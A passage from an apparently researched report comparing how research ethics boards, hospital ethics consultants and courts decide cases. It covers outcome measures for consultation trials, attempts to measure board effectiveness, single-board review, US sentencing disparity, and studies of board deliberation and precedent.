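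The table gives the result with the offer of consultation, then the result without it. For the first two trials, hospital and intensive-care days are averages for patients who died. For the third, they are medians for all patients.

| | Schneiderman and colleagues | Andereck and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 551 | 384 | 62 |
| Reason for consulting | A present or imminent conflict over values | Five days in intensive care | A request from a doctor or nurse |
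| Died in hospital | 63% / 58% | 32% / 25% | 79% / 72% |
| Days in hospital | 8.7 / 11.6 | 23 / 21 | 25 / 70 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.4 / 7.9 | 11 / 11 | 17 / 30 |

In all three trials, more patients died in the consultation group. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Nanavaty warns that the first trial may have been too small to detect a real one. A rough pooling of the three trials, which leaves out a smaller pilot trial by Schneiderman's group, gives a difference of about six percentage points, with a margin of error almost as large. So nobody has shown that consultation leaves mortality unchanged.

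Extra deaths before discharge would not necessarily indicate harm, because a patient who never wanted a ventilator will die sooner once the doctors learn this and remove it. But if consultants were persuading families to give up on patients who would have recovered, the harm would be very serious. The trials counted deaths without distinguishing between these two kinds.

### Whether treatment is wasted if the patient dies

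The two American trials counted life-sustaining treatment as "nonbeneficial" if the patient died before leaving hospital. Andereck and colleagues' definition also required that the patient had spent five days in intensive care. Critics object that defining benefit this way builds a value judgment into what looks like a medical measurement.

Part of the problem is that the measure depends on outcomes known only in hindsight. About 40 percent of the patients in Schneiderman's trial left hospital alive, although all of them had been, or were expected to be, the subject of a conflict over treatment. Suppose a ventilator gives each of ten patients a 40 percent chance of survival, and four survive. The measure would count four useful treatments and six wasted ones, even though all ten patients had the same reason to accept the ventilator.

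The definition also assumes that extra days are worth nothing to someone who will die in hospital. A patient may want those days so a daughter can arrive from abroad, or may believe that life should continue as long as possible. Nanavaty recalls the mother of a dying woman asking, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?" A shorter stay is an improvement only for patients who did not want a longer one, and its length doesn't show which patients those were.

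Schneiderman and colleagues knew that families might see consultation as a pretext for "pulling the plug". Their case for counting shorter stays as a benefit rests partly on mortality, which they predicted consultation would not raise. If the same patients would have died anyway, consultation only shortened their dying. Staff and the relatives who made decisions for patients also told them that they were satisfied with the consultations and did not feel coerced by the consultant.

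The relatives' answers are the stronger part of this defence, because the relatives knew the patient and could have objected. Later trials have made the argument from mortality weaker than it was in 2003. Even if mortality was unchanged, that would show only that consultation did not cause more deaths, and the value of the lost days would still be in question.

Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, suggest a way to avoid the difficulty. An outcome is easier to defend if it matches the patient's lasting values or prevents something that patients and clinicians agree is bad, such as pain. A trial could record what each patient had said about life support before falling ill, then check whether the treatment followed those wishes. This measure would count a longer stay as a success for one patient and a failure for another. It would not work for patients who had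 never expressed a view, who are among the hardest cases.

### Satisfaction as the usual measure

Most evaluations of hospital ethics services are much weaker than these trials. Bell and colleagues found 48 studies of ethics consultation, 27 of them American. Few used a validated measurement tool, meaning one tested to make sure it measures what it is supposed to. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, Crico, Sanchini and colleagues (2020) reviewed 29 studies and found no standard tool. The studies most often measured whether users, mainly doctors and other staff, were satisfied, and they nearly always were. Only three of the 29 studies asked patients or their families.

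Satisfaction is a poor guide to quality even when researchers ask everyone. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor may be pleased with a consultant just because the consultant took the doctor's side, while a family may resent excellent advice because it was not what they hoped to hear. They cite an earlier proposal that evaluators measure the ethical quality of the result, satisfaction, education and the resolution of conflict. By 2014, no published study had produced an instrument for measuring ethical quality.

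Schildmann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to uncertainty about how consultation is meant to work. A consultant may correct a misunderstanding, calm a quarrel, explain the law or recommend a decision, and a trial that tests all of these together can't show which one mattered. Moral case deliberation, one of the services they compared, has staff discuss a case together to make them more aware of moral questions in their daily work, so days in intensive care would be a poor measure of its success.

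Consultation can still be tested. Bell and colleagues note that researchers evaluate other complicated, personalised treatments, including mental health care, by first agreeing on the purpose and then comparing the service with usual care. Ethics consultants haven't agreed whether their purpose is to mediate, to protect the patient's wishes or to recommend the right answer. Until they do, researchers can judge the same consultation a success in one study and a failure in another.

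### Whether research boards protect anyone

Research boards have reviewed studies for half a century, but no trial has tested them in the way that trials have tested hospital ethics. GAO reported in 2023 that the two American regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) in the federal health department, had never assessed how well the boards protect research subjects. The regulators' inspectors check whether boards follow the rules, such as those on membership and procedure.

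In 1998 the health department's inspector general had already recommended that officials work with boards on performance measures, and a presidential commission asked for something similar in 2011. Experts and officials told GAO that this hadn't happened because there are no validated measures and little money to develop them. They also said that a board is only one of several safeguards, alongside the researcher, the sponsor and the institution, so it is hard to tell which of them kept a subject safe.

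When officials revised the federal rules, they considered one direct measure, which was to have researchers report adverse events to a central database. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence during a study, whether or not the study caused it. OHRP thought the database could reveal whether studies approved by some boards harmed more people than studies approved by others. Many commenters doubted that such varied data could support general conclusions, and the final rules left the database out.

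A trial that exempted some studies from review at random would be more informative, but it would violate the review requirement for most federally supported research. Regulators could still randomise the kind of review each study receives. They could also insert invented protocols with known flaws into boards' ordinary work, as Goldman and Katz did in 1982. GAO's possible substitutes for a direct measure include such mock protocols, peer audits of meetings, and surveys of board members, researchers and subjects.

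### Four proposed measures

GAO recommended that the regulators bring experts together to find a measure, and in October 2024 they held a public webinar. OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarizes the discussion. The speakers considered four candidate measures and had doubts about all of them.

Rachel Lally of Penn State University thought that monitoring studies after approval could help, but that doing it well takes money. Auditors visit a research team and check its consent forms, records and procedures. This mainly checks the researchers, so if a board approves a dangerous plan and the team follows it exactly, the auditors will find nothing wrong. Lally held that the most meaningful measure must be how well subjects are protected, which is "not about paperwork".

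Accreditation and peer review assess the board more directly. The main American accrediting body sends trained reviewers to examine an institution's whole system for protecting subjects. In a 2021 survey it commissioned, 73 percent of respondents thought accreditation strengthened that protection. But the respondents were administrators of accredited programmes, who are likely to believe in accreditation because they worked hard to earn it. Only 103 of the 253 administrators approached replied.

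In a cheaper scheme set up by the University of California and Stanford, staff from other boards read a board's policies, interview its members and watch it meet. Benjamin Mooso, who helps run the scheme, acknowledged that a visit shows only how the board is working at that time and does not examine what happens to research subjects.

Asking the subjects themselves would fill that gap, but Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the commercial review company Advarra, objected that their experiences depend too much on luck. Suppose a careless board approves a study of 50 people with a 4 percent risk of serious injury to each, when a careful board would have insisted on a version with a 2 percent risk. The riskier version has a 13 percent chance of seriously injuring nobody, while the safer one has a 26 percent chance of seriously injuring two or more people. Subjects also can't easily tell who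 is to blame. A consent discussion may be confusing because of the form, which the board approved, or because of the researcher who explained it.

This objection is strong for a single study but much weaker for a board that reviews hundreds, because luck tends to average out. The comparison would still have to allow for some boards reviewing riskier research. Gelinas preferred to ask whether a board's decision was justified by the information it had at the time. That would be fairer to boards, but a second group of experts would have to judge the first, and their verdicts might be no more consistent.

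The sociologist Laura Stark proposed judging the quality of a board's deliberations. Researchers can sit in on meetings, though Stark said this method needs to be better defined. They can also ask members afterwards, but members may misremember. A well-run discussion might still end in a bad decision, so researchers would also need to show that better deliberation leads to safer research. Holly Taylor, the bioethicist who moderated the webinar, concluded that the field did not yet know how to measure any component of effectiveness well.

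In 2026, GAO's tracking page still listed this recommendation as only partially addressed, and its latest entry was from June 2024. SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee on human research, had recommended common definitions, new measurement tools and grants to study them. According to Mondaq's *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*, the committee's March 2025 meeting never took place, and the government has since disbanded the committee.

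Report on Research Compliance's *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to Fix OHRP, Common Rule* (2025) quotes Klote, the dismissed official, as doubting that OHRP had enough staff for "new initiatives". Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder, still calls for performance standards in its policy brief *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*. It argues that a board can pass an inspection while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk.

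Boards may be useful even without a measure of their effect. Researchers who know that a board will read their plans may drop the worst ideas before submitting them, and the board's files wouldn't show this. But a board that prevented nothing could defend itself with the same argument.

### One board for many sites

Governments have been more willing to change how boards work than to measure what they achieve. The main American reform addresses the disagreements and delays that arise when every hospital's board reviews the same study. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded. Since January 2020, federal rules have required this for nearly all federally funded research at more than one American institution. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar rule for the studies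 the agency regulates. CTTI, a body that works to improve clinical trials, still describes that extension as "potential" in *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that central review saves time. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that used a central board for large cancer trials with hospitals that used their own. Those using the central board obtained approval about 34 days sooner, and their research staff spent about six fewer hours on each review. However, the hospitals chose whether to join, and those that did may already have been more efficient. A compulsory scheme also has to include reluctant institutions, each of which must sign an agreement with the reviewing board. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not allow some of its university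 partners to act as the reviewing board, according to *Report on Research Compliance*.

Evidence about the quality of review is much scarcer. GAO notes that institutions may now have to rely on outside boards but have no way to assess how effective those boards are. The reform went ahead without a measure of effectiveness, even though it made the need for one more urgent.

Using a single board removes contradictory verdicts on the same study, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Suppose a study at 20 hospitals has a dangerous flaw, and any board has a 70 percent chance of noticing it. If each hospital's board reviews the study independently, about 14 will notice the flaw and six will miss it. If one board decides for everyone, there is a 70 percent chance that all 20 hospitals are protected and a 30 percent chance that none is. Each hospital is equally likely to be protected under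 both systems. But with 20 boards, at least one is almost certain to notice the flaw, and it can warn the others.

This makes the choice of board more important than it was under local review. In a presentation on the FDA's proposal, CareQ (2025) lists the concern that poor review processes will spread across more studies. An excellent board's good practices would spread too. Two companies already review much of the country's drug research, so a single board's weaknesses could affect many studies. Without a measure of effectiveness, a hospital has little basis for choosing a board beyond its speed, price and reputation.

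### The federal sentencing guidelines

American criminal courts tried a more ambitious reform and later partly reversed it. In 1984, a decade after Partridge and Eldridge showed how widely federal judges' sentences varied, Congress created a commission to write sentencing rules. The rules took effect in November 1987 and bound judges in most cases.

The guidelines work by adding points. Robbery starts at offence level 20. Brandishing a gun adds five levels, and an early guilty plea normally subtracts three. The judge then looks up the result, level 22, in a table with 43 rows for offence levels and six columns for the offender's criminal history. For a first offender, the table gives 41 to 51 months in prison. While the rules were binding, a judge could go outside the range only for reasons that the commission had not adequately considered.

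*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used the random assignment of cases to test whether this worked. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges with comparable cases differed by 17 percent, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, they differed by 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell proportionally more than the number of months because sentences had become longer. The figures imply that the average rose from about 29 months to about 35.

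Even the one-month fall may overstate the improvement. The same reform abolished parole, which had allowed many prisoners to leave long before their sentences ended. Afterwards, prisoners had to serve at least about 85 percent of their sentences. If they had previously served 60 percent, the old 4.9-month difference would have meant 2.9 months in prison, and the new 3.9-month difference would have meant 3.3. On that assumption, the judge affected a prisoner's release date slightly more after the reform than before.

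The guidelines also gave prosecutors more influence, because the range depends heavily on the charge. If the prosecutor charges the armed robber with a separate crime of brandishing a gun, the robber faces seven extra years that the judge must impose. The range for the robbery drops to 24 to 30 months, so that the gun is not counted twice. The total is at least nine years, instead of about four for the same conduct. A study of differences between judges will not detect this disparity if prosecutors' decisions affect every judge's cases equally.

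In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to trial by jury because they made judges raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the guideline range, but they may choose a sentence outside it, and later rulings made it harder for appeals courts to overturn such sentences.

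Disparity between judges grew after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. Under the binding guidelines, defendants whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received sentences 2.8 months longer than those with an average judge. This gap roughly doubled under the advisory guidelines. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced anyone under binding guidelines, seemed less attached to the guidelines than judges appointed earlier. Some of the earlier uniformity had apparently become habit, which lasted for a while after judges were no longer bound.

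In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the sentencing gap between black and white defendants with similar cases widened by almost two months after *Booker* gave judges more discretion. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the ruling, and prosecutors had begun to charge black defendants with offences carrying longer minimum terms. The binding rules had therefore been limiting some bias as well as inconsistency in sentencing.

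But the rules contained biases of their own. Following a 1986 statute, the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people convicted of crack offences were black. Judges applied the ratio consistently for years, while the sentencing commission told Congress that it was unjustified. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from the ratio if they disagreed with the policy, and Congress cut it to 18 to 1 in 2010. Judges who departed from the ratio made sentencing less uniform but, in the commission's view, fairer.

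### Uniformity and the particular case

A rule makes decisions more uniform by requiring evaluators to ignore some differences between cases. Whether this improves the decisions depends on how much those differences matter and how inconsistently evaluators would respond to them without the rule.

Suppose two robbers fall in the same cell of a sentencing table, but one acted under threats, which the table leaves out. The right sentence is two years for that robber and six for the other. A rule that gives both four years is consistent but wrong by two years each time, so its average squared error is 4. Now suppose judges consider the threats and are right on average, but their sentences for the same case vary. If this noise has a standard deviation of one year, their average squared error is 1 and they do better than the rule, but with a standard deviation of three years their error is 9 and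 the rule does better. In general, when the rule and the judges are both right on average, the rule does better if the judges' noise exceeds the variation in deserved sentences that the rule ignores.

Researchers can't estimate that variation without deciding which facts should count, and people who argue about sentencing tend to disagree about that. People who think a hard childhood is irrelevant to punishment will see little loss in a rule that excludes it, while those who think it matters a great deal will say the rule treats very different people alike.

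The balance differs between a research board's tasks. A checklist would have caught the elements missing from the lung-injury trial's consent forms, but deciding whether a risk is worth taking is harder to reduce to a list. At the 2024 webinar, Taylor argued that the goal is not for all boards to reach the same conclusion and that consistency is the wrong measure of effectiveness. The possible exceptions to the FDA's proposed rule reflect a similar concern. According to CareQ, they include studies of highly specialised products that call for local expertise.

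But attention to the particular case justifies different decisions only when the cases differ. A board that knows its hospital is short of intensive-care nurses has good reason to refuse a trial that another hospital's board approves. The English committees that split over the premature-baby trial had no such reason, because they were reviewing the same application for the same group of hospitals.

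Ethics consultation leaves far more to judgment than the sentencing table does. Bell and colleagues quote the view that consultants should allow for "a plurality of possible 'right' answers" and adapt to each patient's values and circumstances. That suits a service that mostly gives advice, because the family and the doctors can reject a recommendation that doesn't fit. Defendants can't reject a sentence, so they have a stronger claim to know the rule in advance and to receive roughly the sentence another judge would have given.

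Advisory guidelines are meant to serve both aims. Federal judges now start from a common range and must explain any sentence outside it. If many of them depart from the range for the same reason, the commission can change the rule for everyone, so one judge's attention to a particular case can eventually benefit others like it. However, making the guidelines advisory also led to the extra disparity that Yang measured.

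## How members deliberate and what reasons they give

Research ethics boards and hospital ethics committees work from much looser instructions than a judge with a sentencing table, which lists the facts to count. Their decision letters seldom show what persuaded the members, so researchers have sat in on meetings, recorded them and interviewed participants.

### From disagreement to a unanimous vote

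*Behind Closed Doors*, by the sociologist Laura Stark (2011), is the fullest account of research boards at work. She followed three American boards for a year, recorded most of their meetings, and interviewed most of their members and a national sample of board chairs. Members typically arrived with serious disagreements about a study, but the final vote was almost always unanimous.

In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, Stark (2012) explains the change by the "warrants", or justifications, that members gave for their opinions. Some cited facts, such as a published failure rate. Others cited personal experience, such as a father who would not understand the consent form. Professional experience, such as how people had reacted in a member's own studies, tended to persuade colleagues most.

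In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Stark argued that the consensus is genuine. But a unanimous vote reached by persuasion is weaker evidence than ten opinions formed separately. Suppose a board's only cancer specialist convinces nine colleagues that a drug's side effects are tolerable. The vote is 10–0, but its accuracy depends on one person's judgment, as it does when voters copy an opinion leader. A second board, whose specialist once lost a patient to the same side effects, might unanimously reject the same study.

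According to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, two members of an English committee who have read the application closely lead the first discussion. The researcher then answers questions, and the committee deliberates again before it decides. The choice of those two members could therefore affect the decision.

Members also judge the researcher. One applicant's misspelling of "principal" annoyed a member of a board that Stark observed. She thinks members treat such slips as a sign that someone might also get a dose wrong. Spelling is a poor test, since a careful scientist may write bad English, but it is sensible to ask whether a researcher is careful, because a careless one can make a safe plan dangerous.

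Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* describes a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues found that boards did not always discuss every criterion in the federal rules. It is hard to know why a board left a criterion out, because members may skip one when the proposed study plainly satisfies it or when nobody has thought about it.

All this evidence comes from boards that agreed to be studied. Six boards turned Stark down at first, and she describes the three she observed as unusually open. According to *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, researchers later approached 49 boards that act as the single reviewer for multi-site studies. Only 20 took part in any way, and the four largest commercial boards declined.

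### Precedents that stay inside one board

Stark also asked 18 boards about an invented study that would test whether employers screen former convicts by race. The boards responded very differently, which she attributes to "local precedents". Members compare a new study with ones their board has handled before, and each board has handled different ones.

Suppose one board has required signed consent forms ever since a subject complained that a telephone interviewer had pressed them into taking part. Another board has never had such a complaint and accepts consent by telephone. Each board is consistent with its own past decisions, but the two will disagree about every telephone study. *Noise* would call this stable pattern noise.

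According to the record of the 2024 webinar published by OHRP and FDA, Stark said that contradictory verdicts from different boards don't always mean that the boards judged arbitrarily. Each board is often fair and consistent by the standard of its own past decisions, though her more recent work shows that interpretations also shift over time, partly as staff and members change. On this account, a board's decisions agree more with its own past decisions than with those of other boards. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from observation and interviews. A direct test would be to resubmit the same protocol to the same board some years later.

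Local precedent helps a scientist who always deals with one board. Stark found that administrators at Princeton and the National Institutes of Health could explain in advance what would worry their members. But local precedent doesn't help a scientist whose study needs approval from 20 boards with different histories.

Precedent can also make a board slow to accept a better practice. In *Research Ethics From the Inside*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the chair of a consulting firm's board describes health surveys in Africa that added a test for syphilis. The test gave almost immediate results and a single dose cured the disease, so some health ministries wanted the survey teams to treat people on the spot. The board and the researchers resisted at first because the firm had never provided treatment during a survey, though the chair now calls the ethical case for it obvious.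 The ministries insisted, and the board came to think they had improved the study.

### Values, personalities and local knowledge

One traditional defence of local review is that communities differ in their values, so a board should know its own community. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman (2011) tested this defence in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, using long interviews with 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions. All favoured local review, and several said it reflected community values, but none gave a clear example of a difference in values. A chair in a farming area said local people were harder to recruit than city people, but attributed this to unfamiliarity with research and drives of up to three hours.

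The interviewees said some boards were "nitpicky" and others "pro-research", depending on the chair, a few vocal members and the institution's history. Several boards had become more cautious after federal audits or research shutdowns at their institutions, or because they feared them. Such boards may be acting as much to protect the institution from the government as to protect research subjects.

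Local knowledge of facts was more useful. One board reviewed a study meant to help young mothers who lived alone and had no older relatives to teach them how to comfort a baby. Its members knew that the researchers' chosen hospital accepted only private patients, so the study would miss the poor mothers who could benefit most. The protocol met almost all the formal requirements. The board urged the researchers to recruit through other clinics but believed it could not insist. A distant board could have reached the same view if somebody had told it about the hospital.

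Klitzman's interviewees were explaining their own boards, and many had a professional interest in keeping review local. They had every reason to give an example of differing values, so the fact that they didn't tells us more than their support for the system. In *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, based on the same interviews, Klitzman reports that some boards have their community members review only limited parts of a study, particularly the consent form. Those boards make little use of the people best placed to speak for local values.

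### Whether boards should judge ethics at all

Andrew Moore and Andrew Donnelly, in *The job of ‘ethics committees’* (2018), distinguish two jobs a board might have. It could check whether a proposal is consistent with an established code, or it could decide whether the proposal is ethically acceptable. The answers can differ, because a code may permit something wrong or forbid something harmless. "Consistent" here means that a proposal fits the code. Two boards applying the same code may still disagree.

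Moore and Donnelly argue that boards should only check proposals against the published code. They appeal to practicality, publicity and the separation of powers. Comparing a proposal with a text is easier than settling what is right. Researchers can read the code before they apply, but they can't know in advance what the members personally think is right. Members who judge by their own sense of ethics are in effect writing the standard as well as applying it.

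One objection is that a board with a bad code would have to approve bad studies. The people who wrote the code could amend it and so correct the fault for every board at once, but the subjects of the study under review can't wait for the amendment. *The goodness of ethics in research ethics review* adds that conflicts between regulations and ethics are to be expected, because regulations are general and each proposal is specific.

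The consulting firm's board faced a conflict of this kind when it reviewed a survey of mostly illiterate people. The researchers warned that many would flee if someone read them a standard consent form. The board settled for a short explanation in plain language, followed by a signature or an X made in front of a witness. A reviewer who could apply only the code could have accepted this only if the code allowed it.

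*Reviewing code consistency is important* (2018) argues that committees must also judge a study's scientific justification, its methods and the competence of the research team. A code can set requirements for all three, but members still need judgment to decide whether a particular study meets them.

Existing codes also contain moral terms. American rules require that a study's risks be "reasonable" in relation to its expected benefits, and nobody can check that without deciding how much risk a benefit is worth. At the 2024 webinar, Luke Gelinas proposed judging boards by the regulatory criteria, which he took to include whether the study is worth doing. Moore and Donnelly's reform would therefore change little unless the authorities also wrote much more specific codes. If they did, boards would stop making value judgments, because the authorities would already have made them in writing the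 codes.

### Hospital committees with few cases

Most hospital committees handle too few cases to build up precedents of their own. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of general hospitals and compared the results with a similar survey from 2000. They estimate that consultations about individual patients rose from 35,000 to 68,000 a year. But the median hospital with a consultation service handled only three a year. Almost all the growth came from hospitals with at least 400 beds, and the median for those with 500 or more was 32. At three cases a year, a committee needs more than a decade to see 40, and few of those will be alike.

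The people giving the advice often have little formal training. Only 8 percent had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41 percent had learned the work without formal supervision. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service fell from 28 to 19 percent between the two surveys.

In *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees*, Pedersen, Akre and Førde show how these committees reason. They had hoped to observe real cases in Norway, but the committees received too few in eight months, so the researchers gave nine committees the same written case and 25 minutes to discuss it. In the case, a 55-year-old man with terminal lung cancer wanted doctors to try to resuscitate him if his heart stopped, and his wife agreed. The medical team thought resuscitation would probably be futile and might break his ribs, which the cancer had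 weakened.

One committee concluded that doctors should attempt resuscitation and another that they should not. A third recommended defibrillation only, and a fourth said it lacked the information to decide. Four committees remained divided, and the last never discussed whether to write a do-not-resuscitate order.

Much of the disagreement came from different guesses about the man's condition. One committee assumed his organs were still working fairly well, so resuscitation might succeed. Others assumed he would either die anyway or spend his last days on a ventilator. His medical records would have settled some of these questions. Committees whose members had relevant clinical experience were more likely to question the facts they were given, while the others tended to accept the medical team's account.

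Members seldom derived an answer from a moral principle. They mentioned principles mainly to identify something important, such as the patient's right to choose, and then talked about what might happen to the patient. Experience sometimes changed which values seemed relevant. One doctor recalled putting a dying child on a ventilator for two hours so that a chaplain could come and baptise the child, and concluded that futile treatment is not always wrong. Members also often asked what doctors could lawfully do, but their colleagues often gave no answer or a wrong one.

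A written case and a short discussion may exaggerate these weaknesses, though five of the nine committees thought the exercise fairly typical of real consultations. Most of the committees were reluctant or unsure about inviting the patient or his wife to a meeting. American services consult families more, but still less than they consult staff. In Fox and colleagues' survey, 91 percent of services often or always spoke individually with clinical staff, and 70 percent with patients or relatives. A committee that hears mainly from the medical team is likely to adopt the team's view of the facts.

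Ethicists don't have a common set of authorities either. Kelly Turner and colleagues asked 95 ethics consultants and educators which references they used, according to the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck. They named 451, of which 315 were named by only one person each. This overstates the disagreement, because different textbooks often make the same point. Turner also says ethicists agree on some matters, such as a competent patient's right to refuse life-sustaining treatment they find too burdensome.

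But two of the most cited documents conflict on when doctors may withhold treatment that a family wants. In 2015, five professional societies called treatment "potentially inappropriate" if it might achieve what the patient wants but doctors believe they have ethical reasons to refuse it. In 2016, the ethics committee of one of those societies called intensive care inappropriate if the patient has no reasonable prospect of surviving outside a hospital or of becoming aware enough to benefit. A patient who wants a few more weeks on a ventilator automatically fails the 2016 test, but under the 2015 one the doctors would have to explain why those weeks don't justify the treatment.

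### Precedent, reasons and appeal in court

Courts and research boards both reason from past cases, but judges publish opinions that later judges must take into account, while boards often rely on institutional memory. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who helps lead a consortium that studies research review, draws this contrast in Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*. The consortium ran a pilot project to see whether boards could summarise their decisions for later use. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* notes that boards document their decisions poorly and are often unable or unwilling to share them.

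In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it. A lower-court judge who wants a different result must show that the new case differs in a way that matters, which lawyers call distinguishing the precedent. A top court may overrule its own earlier decision. Judges normally have to explain in public why they distinguished or overruled a precedent.

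Precedent produces agreement only among courts that answer to the same higher court. America's regional courts of appeals sometimes adopt conflicting rules, and each court's rule binds the trial courts in its region until the Supreme Court chooses between them. In the meantime, the regional courts resemble Stark's boards, each of which follows its own past decisions. Research boards have no higher body to settle their differences, so those differences can last indefinitely.

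Published dissents keep losing arguments available to later judges. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a majority's moral disapproval of a practice was not a sufficient reason to ban it. His dissent did not help anyone convicted over the next 17 years, but in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) the Court overruled *Bowers* and adopted his reasoning. A research board's records give later members fewer arguments to draw on because, as Stark found, they present the board as a single actor with a single opinion.

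Appeals correct mistakes of law better than mistakes of fact. American appeals courts usually decide for themselves what the law means but accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Since 2002, the immigration appeals board has treated an asylum judge's findings in much the same way, including whether the applicant is telling the truth. Appeals therefore do least to correct judgments of credibility, on which Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected asylum judges to differ most.

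Written reasons show what a judge is prepared to defend, which may not be what decided the case. Democratic and Republican appointees can both write competent opinions for opposite results. A losing litigant can still check a written opinion for false premises, which isn't possible when judges vote without giving reasons.

### Waldron and Dworkin on judges as moral reasoners

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that this practice of giving reasons suited courts especially well to questions about rights. In *The Forum of Principle* (1981), he argued that judicial review turns some fundamental disputes from contests for political power into questions of principle. A legislature may refuse an unpopular group because it has few votes, but a court owes each claimant an answer based on their rights. Dworkin also held that words such as "cruel" and "equal" in a constitution state moral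 principles, so judges must reason morally to apply them.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, doubts that judges do this better than legislators. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he compared *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion, with the British Parliament's 1966 debate on legalising abortion. Members of Parliament argued directly about the status of the fetus and the situation of pregnant women. The American judges gave those questions only a few paragraphs of a long opinion, and most of the rest dealt with precedent, history and legal doctrine.

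Waldron adds that judges who disagree settle the matter by majority vote, as legislators do, but there are only a few judges and the public usually can't remove them. His argument applies to societies with a working democracy whose citizens generally take rights seriously and disagree in good faith about what those rights are. It is much weaker where a majority shuts a minority out of politics, which is where Dworkin's case is strongest.

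Waldron's comparison rests on one famous pair of documents, and a legislature's best debate may not be typical. But he is right that legal reasoning and moral reasoning are different skills. A judge must respect texts and earlier rulings that a person starting afresh could reject. That makes the judge more predictable but may lead to a worse moral answer when the texts or rulings are unjust.

### Replacing a moral question with a narrower one

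Waldron's complaint suggests that all three institutions may reach verdicts on disputed values by replacing an open moral question with a narrower one that their members know how to answer. New Jersey's prognosis committees, for example, forecast whether a patient would recover and left the court to rule on the right to refuse life support. Stark found that research boards worry about consent more than anything else, and members can discuss a consent form without agreeing on what the research is worth. Hospital ethics consultants often avoid choosing between acceptable answers. Fox and colleagues reported that they recommended a single best course in 46 percent of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 50 percent.

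A court can make a dispute easier to judge by narrowing the question. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), a nearly complete dam in Tennessee threatened the snail darter, a small fish that a biologist had discovered in 1973, during construction. The Supreme Court asked what the Endangered Species Act required, rather than weighing the fish against the dam, and stopped the project. The judges did not need a theory of the value of species, and their critics could check the ruling against the text. Congress then set up a committee to weigh such conflicts. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, partly because the project was a poor investment, but Congress overrode it in 1979 and had the dam finished.

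Narrowing the question does not always bring agreement. English committees reviewing the same trial of premature babies disagreed over consent, because whether silence counts as consent is a moral question. A narrow question also does not guarantee care. Most of the consent forms for the lung-injury trial omitted elements on a federal list. Such mistakes are easier to find when the question is narrower, provided someone checks for them.

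Some boards take on broader questions anyway. The consulting firm's board reviewed a court-ordered study of people whose water a manufacturer had contaminated. The survey was unlikely to hurt anyone, but the manufacturer's lawyers had specified a design that would understate the damage to people's health. The board treated residents' possible loss of compensation as a risk of the research and tried to strengthen the design. The client then cancelled the contract.

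Choosing a narrower question can also decide the moral one without anyone defending the answer. In *Roe*, the Supreme Court declined to settle when life begins and asked what the constitutional right to privacy covered. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe*, the Court again took no position on the moral status of the fetus. It asked whether a right to abortion was rooted in the nation's history and traditions, and reached the opposite result. Someone who believes that a fetus has a full right to life could not regard *Roe* as neutral, nor could someone who believes that women have a moral right to abortion see *Dobbs* that way.

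Shea makes a similar complaint about clinical ethics consultants in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* (2024). He argues that they mostly apply their profession's consensus rather than seek moral truth. He thinks this fails to escape moral disagreement and leaves vital questions unanswered for the people ethicists are supposed to help. A family deciding whether to stop treatment may want to know what is right, and learn only which choices the profession accepts. Many families probably wouldn't want a stranger at the hospital to decide what is right for them, but a consultant who presents the consensus as the moral answer claims more than the consensus can support.

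Under American federal rules, research boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. This keeps boards from blocking studies whose conclusions their members dislike. It also means that a board can properly approve a study that treats every participant well, even if others will use its findings to do harm.

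## Investigations and records of capture

Board members and judges who deliberate carefully and explain their reasons may still favour whoever pays, employs or appoints them. Investigators can often document such ties, for example a drug company's stake in the firm that reviews its trials. Proving influence is harder, because they must show that the decisions would have been different without the tie. Most of the evidence about ethics boards shows only that ties exist, because the boards deliberate in private. Courts publish their decisions, and researchers have sometimes found measurable changes in them linked to such ties.

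### An undercover test of three boards

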